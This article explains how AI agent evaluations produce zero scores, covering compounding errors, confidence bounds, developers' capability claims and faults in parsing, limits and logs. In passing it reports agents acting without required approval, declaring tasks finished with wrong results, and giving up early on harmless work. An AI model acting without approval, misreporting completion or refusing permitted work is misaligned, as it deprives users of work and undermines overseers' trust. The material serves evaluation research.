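*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested execution on a less uniform task. The models received two numbers and a procedure such as "add S1 and S2 to get S3, then subtract S2 from S3 to get S4". Procedures had 5 to 95 steps. The team ran more than 55,000 evaluations on 15 models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to over a trillion parameters, with one run per problem. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

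The equal-step formula fits these averages very poorly. A success rate of 63% over 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, which would give a success rate of only about 0.015% over 95 steps. The observed rate was 20%, more than a thousand times higher, probably because the averages combine very different models and problems. Two models scored very low at every length. Scores were also about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction problems than on multiplication and division, where some answers exceeded 10^190 and the grader compared them to three decimal places. The 20% probably comes mostly from strong models on easy problems.

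Missing answers also contributed to the fall in accuracy. The grader could read only answers inside specific tags, and the share of outputs with such an answer was about 25 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. The prompt may have made this worse, since it required models to show every intermediate step but also to output only the tagged answer. The 43-point drop in accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to more arithmetic mistakes.

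Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. A model that stops after 60 of 95 steps may have done all 60 correctly. When the first answer was wrong, the models almost never gave a correct one later in the same output.

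The researchers also varied how far back a step could reach for its inputs. Average accuracy was about 24 points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier than when they depended on the immediately preceding result. This fits the idea that models have trouble keeping track of older results, but part of the difference may come from mixing operations. Many of the procedures with the shortest reach used a single operation throughout, such as addition, while all those with a longer reach mixed the four operations. Mixed procedures scored about 22 points lower than single-operation ones.

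### Wrong plan, wrong step or lost state

Transcripts can show which kind of failure caused a zero. In a decomposition failure, the model divides the task into the wrong subgoals or puts them in the wrong order. In an execution failure, the plan would work, but the model gets a step wrong. In a loss of state, the model no longer keeps accurate track of what it has done or of the current situation. A model could fail the earlier pump-buying task in any of these ways.

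| Failure | Example | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The model plans to order from the first supplier that has the pump, without comparing prices | Every action follows the plan and works, but the plan cannot achieve the goal |
| Execution | The model plans to compare all three prices but reads 1,240 as 1,420 | The plan is sound, and one particular action departs from it |
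| Loss of state | The model places the right order, forgets that it did so and orders again | A later action conflicts with an earlier result or with the database |

The product formula doesn't account for a bad plan. If a model finds a workable plan in 2% of its runs, its success rate can't exceed 2%, however well it carries out the steps. An evaluator who checks only whether each action matches the model's own plan could record a step accuracy of 100% and no successes.

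One kind of failure can cause another, so the most visible problem in a transcript may not be the original one. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated records of failed agent runs for signs of self-conditioning. They estimate that it contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Some of the labels they counted describe illogical plans caused by earlier errors. In one ALFWorld run, the agent omitted the objects it had visited from one note, then from every later note. The researchers warn that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

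Other failures leave no obvious trace. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the correct value for each square. The agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished. In 393 of those, or 37%, the grid contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as set. The software confirmed only that it had stored the value, not that the value was correct, so an evaluator who reads only the confirmations would miss the error too.

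The same team tested what happens when an agent's record doesn't match the actual state of the database. They paused runs just after an agent had changed the database, then separately varied whether the record reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. Two models continued from each combination.

| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 45% of tasks completed | 28% |
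| Change present in the database | 38% | 49% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points, as one would expect if the models often trusted the record without checking the database. When the researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, most showed the same pattern.

Hiding an error from an agent is a poor substitute for repairing it, which limits an apparent remedy for self-conditioning. In the running-total task, models did better after the researchers corrected their past answers. Pakhomov and colleagues tried something similar with the grid. They rewrote the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid. The agents' accuracy on upcoming squares fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the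 same length. Many of these runs reached their 24-step limit, which may account for some of the gap.

### All-or-nothing scoring as a second multiplier

A model can complete every step and still fail if the result must also meet several requirements. Suppose a grader checks five independent requirements, and completed runs meet each one 80% of the time. Only about 33% of completed runs will meet all five. If the model completes the steps in half of its runs, its end-to-end success rate is about 16%.

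METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined such requirements in an August 2025 study of real software work. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR ran the agent's code against tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and a run passed only if it satisfied every test. One task, a function that cuts up text without splitting emojis, had 26 tests. Overall, the agent passed in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

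METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without substantial further work. None was mergeable, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, one still lacked some core functionality, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems.

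Multiplication only partly explains this zero. All four submissions lacked adequate tests, which alone would have ruled them out. They were also closer to passing than a zero suggests. METR estimates that a person could have made them mergeable in an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers took for the whole job.

These estimates are rough, and the original maintainers did not review the work. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it made little effort to improve the agent's performance. The results cover one early-2025 model on a few tasks, but they show that the same runs can have a success rate of 38% or zero, depending on what counts as success.

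### The debate over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks that small models failed almost completely and larger ones could do. They called the abilities that appeared only in larger models emergent. If such jumps are real, developers may be unable to predict what a larger model can do.

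Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a simpler explanation for sudden jumps in scores in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens and the grader accepts only an exact match. As the accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

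"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method causes sudden jumps in performance, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Most of the jump disappeared when the score counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Adding more test questions also showed that smaller models sometimes answered correctly, which a shorter test had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

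Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is not much use. His 2022 paper had already warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a sudden rise in useful answers can matter a great deal even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother measures of success. If compounding errors cause the zero scores, then accuracy on individual steps should still improve from one model to the next.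 If step accuracy also stays at the level of guessing, compounding is not the explanation.

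## What zero successes in a number of runs can show

A model with a step accuracy of 90% completes a 50-step task about once in 194 runs, so an evaluator who runs it ten times will see no successes about 95% of the time. Ten failures still rule out high success rates, because a model that usually succeeds would hardly ever fail ten times in a row. How much a score of zero rules out depends on the number of runs and on whether they are independent.

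### From a zero to an upper bound

If each of n independent runs succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on the success rate, U, is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than U, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, U is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces bounds of this kind to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

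The Wilson interval is a common alternative. It contains every success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With zero successes, its upper limit is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Result | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% | 32.4% |
| 0 of 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 13.3% |
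| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 0 of 256 | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.48% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% |

The Wilson limits are higher mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. An exact two-sided interval has upper limits of 36.9% for 0 of 8 and 1.43% for 0 of 256. Evaluators should therefore state which kind of interval they used.

The simplest textbook interval, the normal approximation, is useless when there are no successes. It uses the standard error at the observed rate, and √(0 × 1/n) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% for any number of runs. The bootstrap intervals for the small model in the eight-operation workflow had no width for a similar reason.

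Over many evaluations of a fixed size, the full method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate of one particular system lies below its bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the bound for false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, explains this distinction. It also warns that evaluators who decide when to stop by looking at the results need a different, sequential method.

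Eight runs per task can easily miss a rare event. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, looked for harmful actions rather than successes, but the arithmetic is the same. In one of his tasks, an agent had to wait for a board's approval before changing a business system. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would show no violation about 26% of the time, and a single run would show none 84% of the time.

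### How many runs a claim needs

An evaluator needs about 3/p runs, all of them failures, to rule out a success rate of p with 95% confidence. That means 299 runs for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Evaluators who record milestones within a task can sometimes get a useful bound from fewer runs.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, sets a stricter standard of 99% confidence. Ruling out success rates of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% then takes 44, 90, 228 and 459 runs without a success, respectively. Its own audits used 96 runs each, enough to rule out a 5% rate. If the true rate were 1%, such an audit would find no successes 38% of the time.

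The more times a model fails in a row, the stronger the evidence that its success rate is below any given level. For example, 299 failures in a row are 20 times as likely from a model that can't do the task as from one that succeeds 1% of the time. Kaur argues that a test with no harmful outputs can hardly distinguish a model that is capable of producing them from one that isn't, however many runs it includes. This is true only if "capable" includes arbitrarily small success rates.

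A better test can be more informative than extra runs. In Kaur's invented example, a procedure elicits a harmful output 90% of the time if a model is risky and 10% of the time if its risk is acceptable. One failed attempt with that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failed prompts in a test where the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

### A program with a known success rate

A bound on a language model's success rate is hard to check because the true rate is unknown. Anand and colleagues could check one because they also ran simple programs whose success rates they could calculate. One program picked the workflow's operations in random order but always chose the right slot. In one arrangement, the eight operations formed two layers of four, and the program had to complete the first layer before starting the second. Its first four choices could be any of 70 equally likely sets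 of operations, and only one set made up the first layer, so its success rate was 1/70, or 1.43%.

In 256 independent tasks, this program should have succeeded three or four times on average. It never succeeded, which had a probability of (69/70)^256, or about 2.5%. The exact one-sided 95% bound for 0 of 256 is 1.16%, so an evaluator who relied on it would have ruled out the true rate of 1/70, or 1.43%. A 95% bound can miss up to 5% of the time, so this miss is not a flaw in the method. The Wilson limit of 1.48% just includes the true rate, but the team added Wilson intervals only after seeing the zeros.

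The program also scored zero in three harder arrangements. The chance of doing so follows from its known success rate in each.

| Arrangement of the eight operations | True success rate | Chance of 0 in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of four | 1 in 70 | 2.5% |
| Two chains of four | 1 in 576 | 64% |
| Four layers of two | 1 in 2,520 | 90% |
| One chain of eight | 1 in 40,320 | 99% |

All four score sheets are the same, although the highest success rate is 576 times the lowest.

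Averaging can hide the problem. The team's overall score for this program on layered tasks averaged four settings, including one with no required order, where the program always succeeded. It scored zero in the other three, so the average was 25.00%. The bootstrap interval ran from 25.00% to 25.00%, which excluded the true average of 25.37%.

### Pooled results and repeated evidence

The small language model's 0 of 256 came from 32 conditions with eight tasks each. Pooling the tasks gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the average success rate over all the conditions, but the bound for any one condition, based on eight tasks, is 31%. Suppose the model could complete 30% of the tasks in the easiest condition and none in the others. Its average would be 0.9%, which is below the pooled bound, and it would fail all eight tasks in the easiest condition about 6% of the time. The pooled result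 therefore can't show that the model is unable to do the easiest kind of task.

Even the 1.2% assumes that the 256 results are independent. Several common features of evaluations break this assumption:

- **Deterministic decoding:** at temperature zero, a hundred repeats of a task normally amount to one run, so the success rate can only mean the share of different tasks the model completes.
- **Shared seeds:** tasks with the same starting values may be easy or hard together.
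- **Related tasks:** a model that doesn't know a software library may fail every task that uses it.
- **Shared state:** an order left in the database by one run may confuse the next.

Evaluators can prevent the last problem by resetting the environment. Khurdi gave every run a fresh copy of the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) warns that attempts at a task must not share database rows, saved tool results or side effects.

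The random-order program shows how misleading it can be to count the same evidence repeatedly. Anand and colleagues ran it on 24 versions of the two-layer arrangement, which differed in features that did not affect this program, such as the number of codes. Each version used the same 256 random orders. Counting every run would give 0 successes in 6,144 and a bound of about 0.05%, but the true rate was 29 times higher.

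A standard correction from survey statistics replaces n with an effective number of runs:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs in each group of related runs, and r is the correlation between results within a group. The small model's 256 tasks used eight seeds, each in 32 conditions, so m is 32. If r were 0.5, the tasks would count as about 15 independent tasks, and the bound would be about 18%. If r were 1, they would count as eight, and the bound would be 31%. The experiment can't show what r is, because a correlation can't be estimated from results that are all zero.

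Other evaluations suggest that the correction can be large. Khurdi cites a correlation of 0.48 between repeated runs of the same task in an earlier agent benchmark, ClawsBench. With that correlation, 100 tasks with five runs each would estimate the average about as precisely as 171 independent runs, not 500.

### pass@k and very large numbers of runs

A model that succeeds in 0.1% of runs has only about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 runs (its pass@100). It needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

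To estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes, evaluators could put the observed rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but the result is too low on average. Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased estimator, which is right on average over many evaluations. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write it as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

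C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the share of sets of k observed runs that contain only failures. Suppose two of ten runs succeed and an evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of those sets contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the simpler formula would give 67%.

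With no successes, the unbiased estimator gives zero for every k up to n, and its estimated standard error is also zero. Milletarì and Kundu stress that this does not prove a true rate of zero. An unbiased estimator is right on average over many evaluations, but a single estimate can be far off. If the true success rate is 0.1% and an evaluator uses 100 runs to estimate pass@100, the estimate will be 0% about nine times in ten and 100% otherwise, while the true value is 9.5%. The upper bound for 0 successes in 100 runs is a success rate of 3.0%, which corresponds to a pass@100 of 95%, so a task with an estimated pass@100 of 0% could have a true pass@100 almost anywhere from 0% to 95%.

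Some researchers have used very large numbers of runs to measure tiny success rates. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method (2023) samples answers until one is correct and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. With it, they found steady improvement among small models that ordinary tests could not detect. The method needs a limit on attempts because sampling would never end for a model with a true success rate of zero. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem. A model with 160 million parameters had a 0.27% success rate on a set of maths problems with one attempt each, but solved 57% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

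Li and colleagues later examined how success rates vary between tasks by giving 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and running each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89.35% of tasks at least once and 10.93% every time. If its success rate had been 51.7% on every task, it would almost certainly have solved each one at least once and would almost never have solved one in all 20 runs. It had no successes on about 54 tasks, but it could still have a success rate of up to 14% on any one of them.

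Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of this model with one trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The further-trained version succeeded more often in single runs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant for pass@5 or pass@20. This fits the idea that the training mostly made existing successes more frequent. They caution that pass@k describes only the current model and does not show the limit of what it could do after training.

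### Success rates that differ between tasks

Milletarì and Kundu use a hierarchical model, which treats each task as having its own success rate and the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population. If M tasks have N runs each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w/N is the average variance that comes from having only N runs per task. More runs per task reduce only w/N. To reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, evaluators need more tasks.

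In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the hierarchical standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which was far too small. The hierarchical formula is useful only if some runs succeed. If every run fails, the evaluator will estimate both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task as zero.

A hierarchical model can also help interpret zero scores on individual tasks, but the answer depends on its assumptions. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are impossible for a language model and it solves each of the others 10% of the time. A task that it fails in all eight runs then has about a 70% chance of being impossible. If it solves each of the others only 1% of the time, the chance is 52%, barely above the 50% before the runs. However many runs there are, some success rates are too small to distinguish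 from zero.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) provides a real example. It evaluates a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on fixing reported problems in public Python projects. AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the paper, but the results of every run are public. Each task had a positive control, a known correct fix that passed the task's tests, and an empty fix failed them.

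The original agent attempted 128 of these tasks eight times each. It solved 10 tasks every time and 35 some of the time, and it never solved the other 83. Nguyen ran two changed versions of the agent in the same sessions, and each attempted the 83 tasks four times. Together, the changed versions succeeded in 10 of 664 runs and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 runs each, counting the original agent's eight.

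A task that the original agent solved one time in ten would have a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, so Nguyen does not say that the changes made seven tasks solvable. More runs of the original agent on the same 83 tasks would show whether it could match the ten successes.

The changed versions' runs give a fairer picture of these tasks than the original agent's do, because their results played no part in choosing the tasks. The 83 tasks were on the list only because the original agent had failed them every time, so its 664 failures can't provide an unbiased estimate of its success rate on them. The changed versions succeeded in 1.5% of their runs, which is above zero but far below the 31% that eight failures allow for a single task. The 76 tasks that remain are again a selected group, and 16 failures on one of them still allow a success rate of up to 17%.

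### When a rare success is only luck

A success in a large number of runs may come from guessing. In the workflow study, a program that put the operations in a valid order but guessed every slot without reading any registers had an average success rate of about 0.13%. With only two codes in each list, it would guess all eight slots correctly once in 256 tries on average, and would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

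Evaluators can compare the number of successes with what guessing would produce. One success in 256 runs on the two-code tasks would be no evidence of ability. With four codes, a guesser succeeds once in 65,536 tries on average, so it would have only a 0.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 runs. Short answers, such as small whole numbers, are easier to guess than a long program that must pass many tests.

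Retries within a run can also let a guesser succeed. In a follow-up experiment, Anand and colleagues allowed up to 56 wrong choices in each workflow. A program completed every task by guessing at random and crossing off codes that had failed, so its perfect score showed only that it could remember which guesses it had tried.

A faulty grader matters more as the number of runs grows. If it wrongly passes one failed run in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of passing at least one of 3,000 failed runs. A single success can show that a task is possible for a model, but only after someone has checked the transcript and the result. Reproducing the success makes luck a less likely explanation, though the grader may repeat the same mistake.

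### Zeros in developers' reports

AI developers sometimes publish zeros as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for claims from eight developers in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. He found suitable documents from seven and audited one claim from each. Three of the claims included the counts needed to calculate a bound.

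| Developer and model | Reported result | Upper bound on the success rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs on one task involving AlphaFold | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks by pass@30 | 9.5% for each task, assuming 30 runs |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each | 9.5% to 45%, depending on the challenge |

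These bounds assume independent runs and apply only to the tasks tested. If Anthropic's four tasks were a random sample of reverse-engineering tasks, the result would be consistent with the model solving up to 53% of such tasks at least once in 30 runs.

The other four claims had no denominator, so readers can't calculate a bound from them. Only Microsoft reported a numerical zero, a 0% rate of self-harm "defects" for Phi-4-Mini, where zero is the desired result. It didn't give an exact count in that claim, and the 0% may be rounded. Amazon, xAI and Meta made their claims in words. Meta, for example, said that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk.

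Singh's audit does not show how common this practice is. He chose one claim per developer under a rule that favoured early documents with counts, and a developer may have published denominators elsewhere. But his findings show that "zero" can refer to runs, tasks or groups of attempts, so developers need to report which they counted and how many there were.

Even a very low upper bound doesn't show why the runs failed. In the pump example, a grader that accepts only "1240" could reject 3,000 correct orders reported as "1,240.00". The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that the rate of recorded success was below 0.1%, even though the model had placed the right order every time.

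## Answers lost to format, limits, refusals and crashes

A grader can turn good work into a zero by rejecting an answer written as "1,240.00". Before grading, a fault in the scaffold, the model's server or the machines they run on can do the same.

AgentBench, an early agent benchmark by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), sorted runs by how they ended. Besides completed runs, it counted those in which the model exceeded the context limit, broke the required format, chose an invalid action or ran out of turns. These categories are still useful, but they leave out refusals and machine crashes.

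| Fault | What the log shows | Count that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answer | A final message that contains an answer, next to an empty answer field | Runs with a final message but no extracted answer |
| Tool call in the wrong form | A call followed by an error about a missing or misnamed argument | Runs in which a needed call never went through |
| Wrong chat template | Often nothing unusual | Requests whose tokens differ from a reference |
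| Output cut off | Text that breaks off in the middle of a sentence or call | Outputs that stopped because of their length |
| Full context window | A request rejected as too long, or missing early messages | Runs with a rejected request or a shortened history |
| Time or step limit | A last action with no final answer after it | Runs that ended at a limit |
| Refusal | A message declining the task, with few or no tool calls | Runs without a real attempt |
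| API or container failure | A server error, a failed login or no log at all | Jobs started, minus jobs with a valid result |

### From the model's text to a tool call

A parser is the code that picks the answer or tool call out of the model's text. If the pump agent writes "I'll order from the second supplier" where the scaffold expects a call in JSON, the parser finds no call to run. If the agent writes valid JSON but labels the price "cost", the tool may reject the call because "cost" isn't in its schema, the list of arguments it accepts. In both cases the model may have chosen the right supplier.

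Sometimes the evaluator's instructions lower a model's score. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran it with a scaffold that told agents to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer, which reduced their accuracy.

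A run can also end normally after a malformed tool call. In one of Nguyen's coding agents, a lead agent passed each task to a second agent. When the second agent stopped after a malformed tool call, the lead agent submitted an empty patch, one with no code changes. An evaluator who counted only unfinished runs would miss this fault but could find it by counting empty patches.

However, failed tool calls are so common that their number alone means little. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, two scientific computing benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed call, even when they completed the task.

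A failed tool call may also be the model's own fault. Li and colleagues analysed the failures of 14 models on their business tasks and found that tool problems were the main failure in an average of 80% of failed runs. But this category included agents that couldn't recover from an unsuccessful lookup or carried on as if a failed action had worked, and a more lenient parser would not help those agents.

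### From the messages to the model's input

A chat template turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model receives, including markers showing whether each passage comes from the user, the model or a tool. If the evaluator's software uses a different template from the one used in training, the model receives input in an unfamiliar format, but the run still finishes and gets a score.

Nguyen ran into a related fault while building a local copy of a coding competition's test for Gemma 4 E4B. The model's name on the local server contained "gemma4", which made the agent software label every tool result with the wrong role. In another known fault, some software stores the model's earlier reasoning in a field that the server ignores. When Nguyen left out the field that the server does read, all 55 passages of reasoning were missing from the model's input.

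The wrong label was detectable from the lengths of the inputs but not from the scores. The faulty setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two rounds, and the competition's platform solved 4 both times. When Nguyen rebuilt 114 inputs from the logs, 106 matched the length the server had recorded if they used the wrong label, and none matched if they used the right one.

Comparing tokens is safer than comparing lengths, because two different inputs can have the same length. When Nguyen planted template faults, checking the length caught them in 13 of 21 test runs, while comparing tokens caught them in all 24.

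### Limits on length, time and steps

A model that reaches its output limit stops writing, perhaps before it has given an answer. This is one of the issues in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. A long conversation can also outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The scaffold may then shorten the history and drop something the agent needs, or the server may reject the request and end the run.

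Limits can lower scores without causing an error message. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite an analysis of cyberattack tasks in which performance rose with the logarithm of the token count, up to 50 million tokens. A test with a much lower token limit would have understated what those agents could do.

Raising a limit helps only agents that reach it, and Nguyen's small E4B agent rarely reached one. Of its 3,212 unsolved runs on the main test machine, 97% ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 0.4% ran out of time. In 93% of the unsolved runs, the agent had submitted a patch that failed the tests.

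The time limit stopped 8.7% of the 104 runs by a larger Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, but none of the small model's 160 runs on the same type of hardware and the same collection of tasks.

### Refusals and early surrender

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where a model declines outright, from soft refusals, where it stops engaging without explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that both lowered scores on a cybersecurity evaluation. If its researchers had not read the logs, they might have concluded that the models lacked the skills to carry out an attack.

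Models also give up on harmless tasks. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested "Fast" and "Reasoning" versions of an agent that answers business questions from the database of a large online marketplace. They used 50 questions with three runs each.

| | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | 73% | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% | 73% |
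| Reached the limit on rounds of tool use | 0% | 16% |

Before grading answers, the team checked the runs for hard errors, failed logins, early refusals and missing data. The Fast version failed this validity check. Under the team's method, evaluators should discard or repeat such a batch before judging quality, because a broken environment can make a capable agent look weak.

That advice may not suit this case. The two versions were meant to differ only in the model. They used the same tools, prompts and test software, and the 300 runs contained only one hard error. The fall from 73% to 0% therefore probably reflects the change of model rather than a repaired protocol, and repeating the Fast runs would probably have produced many of the same refusals.

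An agent that stops refusing may still fail for other reasons. For ten finance questions, experts wrote out the method they expected, including how to break a result down into its causes. The Fast version scored 3% on this breakdown and the Reasoning version scored 10%. An evaluator who required the full method would still see scores near zero.

Evaluators should count refusals separately instead of dropping them or treating them as wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses in 110 of 150 runs and answers correctly in 30 of the other 40. It succeeds in 20% of all runs and 75% of those it attempts. A company that wants to use the model as it is should care about the 20%. The 75% may be a better guide to the model's ability, but it will be too high if the model refuses the hardest questions.

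### Crashes and missing results

Changes to a model's API, the interface through which the evaluator's software sends it requests, can break a test that used to work. When OpenAI removed one option from its API for o3 and o4-mini, several of the scaffolds Kapoor and colleagues were using stopped working.

An agent's environment can also fail. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met a barrier such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. Barriers may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures, since an agent can get round a barrier and then fail for another reason. The only way to measure how much a barrier lowers scores is to fix it and rerun the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite one case in which just installing missing packages improved performance on a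 cybersecurity test by 10%.

Some crashes leave no result. Technical faults interrupted 24 jobs in Nguyen's largest experiment. Sixteen left an error record, but the other eight appeared only in the list of started jobs. Nguyen repeated each interrupted job once. Evaluators should set such a rule in advance, because repeating only the disappointing runs would inflate the score.

### Log analysis as a method

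Log analysis is the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a clear purpose. Its example is a quality check on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, done before anyone interprets the scores.

Kirgis and colleagues add three principles. The logs must contain everything needed to answer the question, such as the full instructions. Evaluators need a written rule for labelling each behaviour, and people should check a sample of the labels. Finally, evaluators should compare how often a behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs, because a tool error that is equally common in both is a poor explanation for failure.

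The researchers tried this approach on τ-bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Using results from 13 models, they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then judged whether failed runs deserved credit, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

A review of 50 airline customer-service tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including one where the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

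Kirgis and colleagues measured pass^5, the probability that all five runs at a task succeed, whereas pass@5 requires only one success. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark had understated the agents' performance by nearly half.

This conclusion assumes that the agents would have done as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as on the other 25. The team removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing and rerunning them. Because half the tasks were faulty, the averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on those tasks. The team had also used low scores to help decide where to look for faults, and removing low-scoring tasks raises an average even if nothing is wrong with them. The errors are good reasons to distrust the old score, but the correct score is still unknown.

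The language models were better at spotting tasks that might be faulty than at deciding which ones were. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty, but about a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. Human judgement also varied. A separate review by Amazon agreed with the researchers on 41 of the 50 tasks.

### Why one fault can affect a whole study

The conditions in a study usually share a parser, a template, a set of limits and the same machines. If a model does the work correctly in a share s of its runs, and a share q of that good work reaches the score sheet, the recorded success rate is

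recorded rate = s × q

If q is zero, every condition scores zero, however much the values of s differ. A small q can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs with a short prompt and 20% with a long one, but the parser can read only 5% of its correct answers. The recorded rates are 2% and 1%. With 25 runs per prompt, there is a 47% chance that both prompts score zero, which would hide the 20-point difference.

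A fault can also affect some conditions more than others. Output limits, for example, matter most in long tasks, and the missing answers can look like arithmetic mistakes, as in the longest procedures that Panda and colleagues tested.

Format faults probably affect small models most, because small models tend to be worse at following detailed instructions. A scaffold that works with a strong model may depend on that skill. Hu and Frank found that extra demands in a test lowered smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores.

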